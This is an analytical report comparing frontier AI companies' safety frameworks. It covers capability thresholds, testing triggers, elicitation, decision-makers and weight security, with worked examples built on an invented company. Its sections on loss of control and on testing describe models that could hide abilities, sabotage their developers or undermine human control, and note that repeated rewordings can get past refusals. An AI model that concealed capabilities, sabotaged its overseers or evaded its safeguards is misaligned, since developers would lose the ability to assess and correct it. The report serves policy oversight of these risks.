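| NVIDIA, 2025 | Named | Named | – | – | Named |
| Naver, 2024 | Named | – | – | Named | – |
| Cohere, February 2025 | – | Malware only | – | – | – |

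Eleven of the twelve companies cover biological or chemical weapons, but only six cover automated AI research, six cover loss of control, and three mention manipulation. Meta considers automated research, but only as a way a model could become better at causing the harms the company already tracks.

The most surprising gap is that version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber operations, more than a year after version 2.2, from May 2025, listed them as a capability that needed more investigation. METR quotes Anthropic as saying at the time that the right threshold was unclear and that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, partly because defenders could use the same abilities. Yet cyberattack is the first area in which OpenAI judged one of its models to have crossed its top threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026.

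OpenAI explains its choices better than most companies. It tracks a danger closely only if there is a plausible route to severe harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, people couldn't have caused the harm with the tools available around 2021, and the effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in version 2 of its framework because it didn't fit these criteria. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research list, arguing that nobody can fully study them without classified information.

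Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law. OpenAI sets no level for manipulation, and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better for this risk than testing it beforehand.

Cohere left out nuclear weapons and autonomous systems on the grounds that the research is immature. That reason has some merit, but Google DeepMind faced the same immature research and still published levels for misalignment, which it marked as illustrative. Outsiders can critique an illustrative level more easily than an omission.

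### Biological and chemical weapons

The next table breaks down how each company words the level at which it starts to worry about people with limited expertise. Meta sorts its threats by outcome, so the table shows its scenarios involving such people.

| Company | Who gets help | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and deploying it | Not stated |
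| OpenAI, version 2, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, 1.1 | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Succeeding at complex laboratory work | What frontier AI would "uniquely enable" |
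| Microsoft, "High" | Someone with medium skills, such as a science education | Developing and delivering a known weapon | Not stated |
| Amazon | Anyone who isn't a subject expert | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon | Other public research and tools |

None of the six companies gives a number for the amount of help, but four describe it with an adjective or adverb. Anthropic writes "significantly", OpenAI and Microsoft write "meaningful", and Amazon writes "material".

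The companies also disagree about how far the attacker has to get. A model that helps a novice produce a dangerous pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's, which requires the novice to be able to reliably produce and deploy the weapon.

Several companies have a higher level for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic considers a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

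Companies define the same labels differently. According to the wording METR quotes, Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person making a known weapon. OpenAI reserves that word for new weapons and for models that can do all the work themselves. A headline that a model is "High" or "Critical" therefore means little unless it names the company.

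### Compared with what?

Uplift is how much better testers do with a model than they would have done without it, so it depends on what else they could have used. Suppose novices complete 15% of a task with web search, 40% with a rival's existing model and 45% with Tarn's new one. Tarn's model adds 30 percentage points over web search but only 5 over the rival's model. If every company measured uplift against the best model already available, the novices' completion rate could rise from 15% to 90% over fifteen releases without any company reporting an uplift above 5 points.

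OpenAI compares each model with the tools available in 2021, so new releases don't raise the baseline. A model can therefore count as dangerous even if a dozen competitors sell something similar. But testing against 2021 requires someone to decide which of today's search engines and databases resemble what people had then. Although this gets harder every year, it is still a smaller problem than a baseline that rises with every release.

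Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also uses a dated baseline, and the example it gives is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes some help from chatbots, so it is slightly more lenient than OpenAI's. Its threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline.

Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Rival chatbots and models that anyone can download arguably fit that description, but Amazon doesn't specify whether they count. The answer could determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

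Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" has a similar problem. METR quotes Meta as basing its thresholds on how far "frontier AI" would uniquely enable an attack. If "frontier AI" means all such models, the comparison is with a world that has none of them, so a rival's model makes no difference. But Meta also writes about "a frontier AI" reaching the critical threshold, which means a single model. If that model alone must enable the attack, Meta's model could never cross the threshold once a competitor had released an equally capable one.

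Google DeepMind compares the model with a baseline that excludes all generative AI, including rivals' chatbots. It then asks how much harm the model adds, which is harder to answer than the questions other companies ask. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. To calculate it, a company needs to know how many people would try, how often they would succeed with and without the model, and how many would die. This is the right question, because a threefold improvement in something nobody attempts isn't dangerous, but it is also the one outsiders are least able to answer.

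### One test result under six frameworks

Suppose Tarn recruits people with science degrees but no laboratory experience and gives them a harmless ten-step protocol that requires the same skills as growing a known pathogen. They complete an average of 15% of the steps with web search and 45% with the model. Tarn can describe this as an uplift of 30 percentage points or as a threefold improvement.

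| Threshold | Has the model crossed it? | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, critical | No | What success rate would count as "reliably" |
| Meta, critical | No | How much uplift separates its "high" level from "moderate" |
| OpenAI, "High" | Probably not | Whether partial success counts, and how novices would do with 2021 tools |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Unclear | Whether help can be significant when most people don't finish |
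| Microsoft, "High" | Probably | Whether 30 points is "meaningful" |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Impossible to tell | How many more attacks would succeed, and how much harm they would do |

The testers' results fall most clearly short of Amazon's threshold, because people who fail at more than half of the steps can't reliably produce a weapon, let alone deploy one. The results also fall short of one of Meta's scenarios, which requires low-skilled groups to carry out such protocols "consistently".

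Under Microsoft's wording, the result is at least arguably "High", since the testers have the science education Microsoft mentions and did far better with the model. If Tarn had recruited people with no scientific training and got the same 45%, the model might instead be "Critical".

OpenAI's threshold is met only if novices can create a threat, and the result does not show that they can. But OpenAI can also use automated tests and expert opinion, and a tripled success rate would be an obvious reason to investigate further. Anthropic's wording is looser, because a model can significantly help someone who still fails.

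The average doesn't show how many testers completed the whole protocol. If each tester with the model has an independent 45% chance of completing each of the ten steps, the chance of completing all ten is 0.45^10, or about 1 in 2,900. Without the model, at 15% per step, it is about 1 in 173 million. But the averages would be the same if 45% of testers with the model and 15% of those without it completed the whole protocol, and the rest completed nothing.

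If one group a year tries to make the weapon, and a success would kill 10,000 people, the model adds about 3.4 expected deaths a year when the steps are independent and 3,000 in the all-or-nothing case. The two answers differ almost a thousandfold for the same headline result. Google DeepMind's threshold is the only one of the six that requires this sort of calculation. It gives no figure for "severe scale", so Tarn could do the calculation and still not know whether its model had crossed the threshold.

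### Cyberattack

Cyber thresholds are easier to test, because a company can build a network and let the model attack it. Some of the wording is also more concrete. In one scenario quoted by METR, Meta's concern is a model that finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software, where finding them would take a team of human experts a month or more, and does so for much less than such a service costs on the black market. An outsider with access to the model could at least try to check whether it can do this.

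Magic, a small Californian developer, gives the most exact figures. One of its illustrative levels is a tenfold cut in what a malicious expert would have to spend to find a *zero-day* (a flaw that the software's makers don't know about) or to break into critical infrastructure. In another, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing power has "a substantial chance" of breaking into critical infrastructure, though Magic doesn't put a number on that chance.

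The larger companies' thresholds differ mainly in how much work the attacker still has to do. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, and Microsoft's "High" level covers meaningful help for someone with low to medium skills. OpenAI classifies a model as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It classifies a model as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

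A model that turns a mediocre hacker into a good one but needs instructions at every step would probably be "High" at Microsoft and might well cross Amazon's threshold. It would not be "Critical" at OpenAI, because a person would still be directing it. Google DeepMind's threshold is again based on added expected harm, so whether the model crossed it would depend on how many mediocre hackers there are.

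xAI has no cyber threshold. The company reported in August 2025 that outside assessments put its models below the offensive abilities of a human professional, and that it therefore relied on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests. It didn't commit to doing anything in particular once its models caught up with the professionals.

### Automated AI research

Companies worry about automated research because a model that speeds up AI development could bring about every other danger sooner, before anyone has safeguards ready. Two of them include numbers in their thresholds for this risk.

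OpenAI calls a model "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

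Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so Anthropic would look for roughly that much in a single year. The company must also find it plausible that AI is largely responsible and that the trend would lead to even faster progress. If better AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold would not be crossed.

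The numbers aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI measures the time between model generations and Anthropic measures overall capabilities. Very roughly, though, a company that went from a new generation every 20 weeks to one every 10 would double its pace and so meet the central condition of Anthropic's threshold, but it would still be far short of OpenAI's four weeks.

When a threshold is met may matter more than how large a speedup it requires. OpenAI calls its one-fifth criterion a "lagging indicator", since the evidence arrives only after months of very fast progress. Anthropic's threshold applies whether the company observes the doubling or only expects it, so Anthropic could act earlier, but outsiders would then have to check a forecast. In either case, most of the evidence is inside the company, and release dates are a poor substitute because companies don't release every model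 they train.

A model also crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at up to five times their cost. Google DeepMind's version, as METR quotes it, requires costs roughly comparable to human labour, and Microsoft's "Critical" level requires a fraction of human labour costs. A model that could do all of the research at three times the human cost would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not the other two. Amazon mentions no cost but requires a model to fully automate research, development and deployment.

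Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. That month, while version 2.2 of its framework was still in force, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Loss of control

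A threshold for loss of control is hard to write because a model that would undermine its developers might also hide the ability. Google DeepMind's illustrative levels address this by describing a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that the company can no longer rule out that it could seriously undermine human control, so a lack of evidence counts against the model. OpenAI reports a similar practice of treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

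Anthropic's threshold is unusual because it depends partly on how people use the model. It covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely, because a company relies on them heavily and they have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. A model could cross this threshold without further training if its developer gave it more access. This seems to describe the danger correctly, but outsiders usually don't know what access a company gives its own models.

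### How much harm, and how likely

Some companies quantify the harm they want to prevent. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, which is close to the definition in California's law. An attack that killed 500 people would meet the second threshold but not the first. Anthropic gives no figure, but refers to existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with legal definitions separately.

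None of these figures is a risk tolerance, because each gives the severity of a harm without limiting its probability. Suppose Tarn and a competitor both want to avoid a disaster that kills 5,000 people. Tarn accepts a 1% chance of it each year, which is 50 expected deaths a year. The competitor accepts a one-in-a-million chance, which is one expected death every 200 years. If both published only the 5,000 figure, their thresholds would look identical.

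Stelling and colleagues require a risk tolerance to state both a probability and a severity, and all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining one. The researchers complain that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. They argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, but it is implied by the choice of safeguards, so outsiders can't easily examine it. They add that a stated tolerance makes it obvious when a company later lowers its standards.

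OpenAI comes close to stating a threshold. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". But its section on accepting risk doesn't specify what probability is acceptable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" without specifying a probability. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead promises to explain whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, which is more candid about the trade-off but even harder to hold the company to.

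Companies can choose a limit on the yearly probability of a catastrophe even though nobody knows how to calculate that probability. Tarn's managers, for example, can decide that they won't accept more than a 1-in-10,000 chance. Until there is a way to calculate the probability, they would have difficulty supporting a claim that a model is under that limit.

### Benchmark scores as limits

xAI replaces most of this with test scores. Its limit of 1 in 20 for answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions applies to a test that it developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For loss of control, its limit is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

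xAI's thresholds leave little to interpret. A model that answers 7% of the restricted questions has failed. Because MASK is a published test, outsiders can also run it themselves and compare their result with xAI's, which they can't do with a threshold like "meaningful uplift".

However, the biology limit measures whether the model refuses to answer, and gives almost no information about what it could do if it didn't refuse. A highly capable model can pass by refusing 96% of the questions, while a model with no useful knowledge fails if it answers them all. METR counts this limit as a capability threshold, but it tests a safeguard. It doesn't cover the risk that someone steals the model and removes the refusals.

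A 5% answer rate could also be less safe than it sounds. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one. Real refusals aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Outsiders also can't verify xAI's result, since the biology test is internal.

The MASK limit is stranger, because a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time is acceptable. xAI doesn't explain why it set the limit at half or how a lower rate would prevent a loss of control. The company plans to add more benchmarks, but they would help only if it also explained how the scores relate to the harm.

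METR groups Magic with xAI because both companies emphasise quantitative benchmarks when assessing their models. But Magic also describes the dangerous abilities and promises to develop detailed tests for them before it deploys frontier coding models. Using a quick benchmark to decide when detailed tests are needed is more sensible.

### The case for thresholds in words

Most companies prefer to define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. A numerical threshold that suits a chatbot may make no sense for a model that controls laboratory equipment.

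Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Another risk is that a company trains its model to score just under the limit without making it any safer.

These are good arguments against making a test score permanent, but weaker ones against publishing one. A company could name its current test and the result that would worry it, then replace both when it had a better test and explain the change. Flexibility also lets a company see the score before deciding what "meaningful" means, so it can always decide that the score wasn't meaningful. Anthropic concedes part of this, noting that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

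The choice between words and numbers may also matter less than both sides assume. Stelling and colleagues would accept a qualitative condition if it is measurable. "A novice completes the protocol without help from an expert" contains no number, yet two observers would usually agree on whether it happened. Amazon's threshold is entirely in words, and it is still clear whether the 45% result meets it. Magic's threshold is a number, a tenfold cost reduction, but two experts could disagree about what finding a zero-day cost before.

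## When companies say they will test, and what result counts

A company learns that a model has crossed a threshold only by testing it, so a late test can make a good threshold useless. Most evaluation triggers, the conditions that oblige a company to test, depend on the stage a model has reached, such as the end of training, first use inside the company or public release. Some are set at regular intervals, such as every six months, and some depend on growth, such as a sixfold rise in performance since the last test. A few depend on a model's score on a quick benchmark.

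The table shows the triggers each company has published. Anthropic's current rules come from version 3.4 of its policy, which it still listed as current on 2 December 2026. Most of the other entries come from METR's quotations of the frameworks.

| Company and version | Calendar | Growth | Benchmark score | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2, May 2025 | Six months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold effective compute | – | – |
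| Anthropic, 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | "Significantly more capable" | – | Public release; 30 days after finding that an internal model is much riskier |
| Naver, 2024 | Every 3 months | Sixfold performance | – | – |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | At least every 6 months | – | – | During and after pre-training; before deployment |
| G42, February 2025 | Internal report at least every 6 months | – | Comparison with an outside model | Throughout the model's life |
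| Magic, 2024 | Quarterly scores to the board | – | 50% on LiveCodeBench | Before releasing a model that beats the coding frontier |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0, September 2025 | – | "Material increase in performance" | – | First external deployment |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | – | "Substantial increase" for agents | – | External release; major changes in deployment |
| Meta, 1.1, July 2025 | – | – | – | First checkpoint in development |
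| Amazon, February 2025 | – | – | – | During training; before deployment and major updates |
| xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere | – | – | – | – |

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic first gave each model a quick check. It had to run a full evaluation if the model's *effective compute* had increased at least fourfold since the last one, or if six months of fine-tuning and better prompting had accumulated. Effective compute includes improvements in algorithms as well as computing power, so a model trained on the same chips with algorithms twice as efficient has twice the effective compute. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full evaluation at any time.

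Version 3.4 no longer includes that rule's compute multiple, and the calendar requirement takes a different form. Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports with test results for every publicly deployed model and for the riskier internal ones. Between reports, it promises an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so the time it takes to decide doesn't count toward the deadline.

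The new rule is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can look up when a report came out, whereas outsiders had no way of knowing when a model passed fourfold effective compute. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), dates the second report to 14 August, ten days short of six months after version 3.0 took effect.

Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere) 10% or less for evaluation frequency. METR credits four of those seven with a testing schedule, because it accepts schedules based on stages, while SaferAI wants tests at a regular interval or after a stated amount of growth. OpenAI's zero seems harsh, since the company promises to test every frontier model it plans to release, and anyone who sees a release therefore knows a test was due. Naver gets 90% for a schedule it describes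 as "our goal" and that nobody outside the company can observe.

If a company commits to testing a model only before public release, staff could use it internally for months before it is tested. OpenAI's testing commitment covers agents that it deploys only internally, if they are a substantial advance. Google DeepMind's firm commitment starts with the first external deployment, though it says earlier tests "may be triggered" when a training run ends.

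Stage triggers also miss improvements that arrive after release. Somebody else may write better software for running the model as an agent, making the model more capable without any change by its developer. A calendar trigger covers this case, and Microsoft cites such improvements as its reason for repeating its tests at least every six months.

Regulators have started to fill some of the gaps. The European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, calls for companies to run light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life and to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. California requires large developers to report on risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

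### How far models move between tests

Whether six months is a long time depends on how fast models improve. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

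At that pace, task length grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months (2^(3/3.6)) and about 3.2 in six (2^(6/3.6)). If a company's best model handles five-hour tasks at one test, its successor would handle nine-hour tasks three months later and 16-hour tasks after six. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so skill in other areas, such as laboratory work, may grow faster or slower.

Anthropic once set a three-month interval between evaluations. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late, which it said had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is reasonable, since a careful test in month four may be worth more than a sloppy one in month three. But at the 2026 pace, task length grows about 2% in three days, while extending the interval from three months to six allows nearly 80% more growth between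 tests.

Growth triggers that count only raw computing power have a different weakness, which is that they miss gains from more efficient algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, effective compute would rise fourfold in log 4 / log 6 years, or about nine months, with no extra hardware. The fourfold rule of Tarn, the invented company, would not require a test in that time because it counts only raw computing power. Naver is partly exposed to the same problem because it suggests the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, but its quarterly tests provide a backstop.

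Anthropic's old rule avoided this by counting effective compute, which outsiders couldn't check. They can sometimes estimate how much hardware a company used, but they rarely know how good its unpublished algorithms are.

The old rule's two halves also covered different situations. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's baseline example, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. The compute rule would come first if progress doubled, because growth would then be 81-fold a year and a fourfold gain would take less than four months. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that Anthropic dropped the compute rule shortly before it would have mattered most. The replacement could prompt testing just as early if Anthropic is quick to call a new model "significantly more capable".

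### Early warnings and safety margins

Full evaluations are slow and expensive, so several companies start with a cheaper test meant to give early warning. Microsoft calls its version a leading indicator assessment. Meta runs an initial set of tests on an early checkpoint and tests further only if the model does well enough.

A warning threshold should be low enough that a company can detect a model's progress and build safeguards before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose Tarn decides that a model is dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours. If models improve at METR's pace and Tarn tests every three months, it should set the threshold at nine hours. If it tests every six months, the threshold should be five hours, or below three hours if Tarn also needs three months to build safeguards.

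This gap between the alarm and the danger is a *safety margin*. Stelling and colleagues want every threshold to include one, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the company admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish it. The company said that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. By version 2.2, the policy required only that a model fall "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. At the fast pace in Anthropic's example, even a real sixfold buffer would last less than five months.

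G42 saves effort by relying on other companies' tests. If its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This approach makes sense for a company well behind the leaders. It works less well for a model with an unusual strength that the benchmarks don't cover, and it stops working once the available comparison models are close to the threshold.

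If a model reaches 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it develops the model much further. This trigger is very clear, but it works only once, because after a model has passed 50%, the benchmark no longer indicates when to test the next one.

### How hard the testers try

Testing on schedule is of little use if the testers don't elicit what the model can do. SaferAI gives elicitation the largest weight among its five criteria for capability testing. The table shows the marks and weighted totals, with the weights in brackets. Anthropic's marks are for version 2.2.

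| Company | Elicitation (30%) | Frequency (25%) | Later improvements (15%) | Outside vetting (15%) | Outside replication (15%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
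| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naver's entire score comes from publicly disclosing when it intends to test. It has disclosed nothing about how much effort it will put into the tests.

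OpenAI makes the most detailed promise, which is to test the model at its most powerful settings, in a version that almost never refuses, and with the best available *scaffolding* (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Anthropic's version 2.2 called for testing models without safety training and with the resources a realistic attacker would have, because someone might trick the model into misbehaving or steal it. The passage on Risk Reports in version 3.4 is looser, promising "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk.

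Other companies leave themselves more discretion. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" without explaining what makes them maximal. Meta tests a model in the form it plans to release and may consider how much an attack would cost. This approach is realistic on the day of release, but Meta acknowledges that money may become less of a barrier over time.

Small omissions in testing can change the result. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including *best-of-N*, in which the model makes several attempts and testers keep the best one. If a model breaks into Tarn's replica network on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic judged that there was a low risk it had seriously underestimated its models, and said it had begun tracking such gaps.

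### Ruling a capability out

Suppose Tarn's model tries to break into the network 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 10%, 30 straight failures would happen only about 4% of the time, so Tarn can be fairly confident the rate is below 10%. If the true rate were 3%, they would happen 40% of the time. Tarn can therefore rule out frequent success with these tools and this much effort, but the model might still succeed occasionally, or do well with better scaffolding.

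In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A test can therefore show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but can't rule this out by itself. To do that, a company also needs either a reason to think that nobody else could elicit much more capability from the model, or a margin large enough to cover the difference.

This gets harder as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests couldn't distinguish an adequate model from a much better one.

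METR, which saw non-public material, was not fully persuaded by Anthropic's February and August Risk Reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

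### Who decides that a result counts

In most frameworks, someone with authority decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses capability levels and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta leaves it to a leadership team. Many of these people are also responsible for the company's commercial success. At Naver, the board or the risk committee makes the final decision.

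Magic's benchmark trigger requires much less judgement. If a model scores 51%, the duty applies whatever managers think, and engineers must tell the leadership and the board immediately.

Whether a company has reached a threshold can depend a lot on judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, is a doubling in the pace of progress that the company either observes or expects. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, after reading METR's published findings, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

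Four days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before the announcement, its system card for the newest model had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. But an outsider could not have worked out from any published score when the announcement was due.

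### Naming the tests in advance

Companies could reduce this uncertainty by naming their tests and pass marks before they see the results. xAI does so for its two benchmarks, while OpenAI keeps its scores out of its framework. Meta partly does so by giving examples of worrying abilities, such as reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level. Magic promises only to develop its tests for dangerous capabilities later.

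Anthropic has moved away from specifying its tests in advance. Its first policy listed placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model works on its own. The company replaced them with tasks it considered better, then conceded that, on one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text too. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

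There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Published test questions end up in training data, and a model can then score well from memory. A detailed test of the hardest steps in making a pathogen would help anyone trying to make one. Evidence about automated research could help competitors go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, for this reason, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

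These are reasons to hide questions, answers and research methods, but not the kind of test, the number of tasks, the effort put into elicitation or the score that would count as a crossing. xAI's biology test is internal, yet its pass mark is public. Anthropic itself promised in version 2.2 to publish key evaluation materials with the sensitive parts removed, and in version 3.4 it promises to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report and aim to justify it briefly. A company that considers even the pass mark too sensitive to publish could give it to an outside reviewer before training ends, so that it couldn't quietly change the mark after seeing the score.

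Keeping the limit secret also does little to stop a company from training its model to score just under it, because the company already knows the limit.

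## What a crossed threshold obliges a company to do

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, its policy didn't require it to stop anything. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must complete some ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It must also test whether its models have picked up dangerous goals. Anthropic itself must become better at getting past its misuse filters than the outsiders it pays to try, and it must report on all of this work.

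Anthropic had already done some of the work on the list. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates the work on testing misuse filters to 6 October, five weeks before the announcement. Zinner points out that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

Other companies attach different duties to their thresholds. These usually include protecting the model's weights and adding safeguards against misuse, and less often showing that the model won't act against its developer. If these measures aren't enough, the company is meant to halt.

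### Protecting the weights

Safeguards against misuse work only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it without filters. Some companies describe the security measures they use, while others describe the attackers they want to keep out.

Amazon describes its security measures the most precisely. In the passages METR quotes, Amazon says it encrypts stored model data with AES-256 GCM, a widely used cipher with 256-bit keys. It protects the keys with a service certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard that requires tamper-resistant hardware. Staff need a hardware security token for access. An auditor with access to Amazon's systems could check each of these measures. But Amazon presents them as existing practice, so they apply whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, and it doesn't specify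 in the quoted passages what it would add afterwards. Encryption also offers little protection against an engineer who is allowed to use the keys.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework bases its security levels on the attackers they are meant to stop. The levels are in line with those of RAND, an American research institute, which run from stopping amateurs (level 1) to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5). Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate it.

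It seems odd that a model that helps people build biological weapons should need less protection from theft than one that speeds up research. Anthropic gives a partial reason in its changelog. Its weapons scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thinks is more likely to happen through a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) than through theft. But a thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

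The RAND levels are also only recommendations. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security that it "otherwise" judges adequate, and it writes that the whole field must adopt level 4. In version 3.4, Anthropic similarly recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND level 4 for automated research, while Anthropic itself plans to pursue research projects that might achieve unprecedented security.

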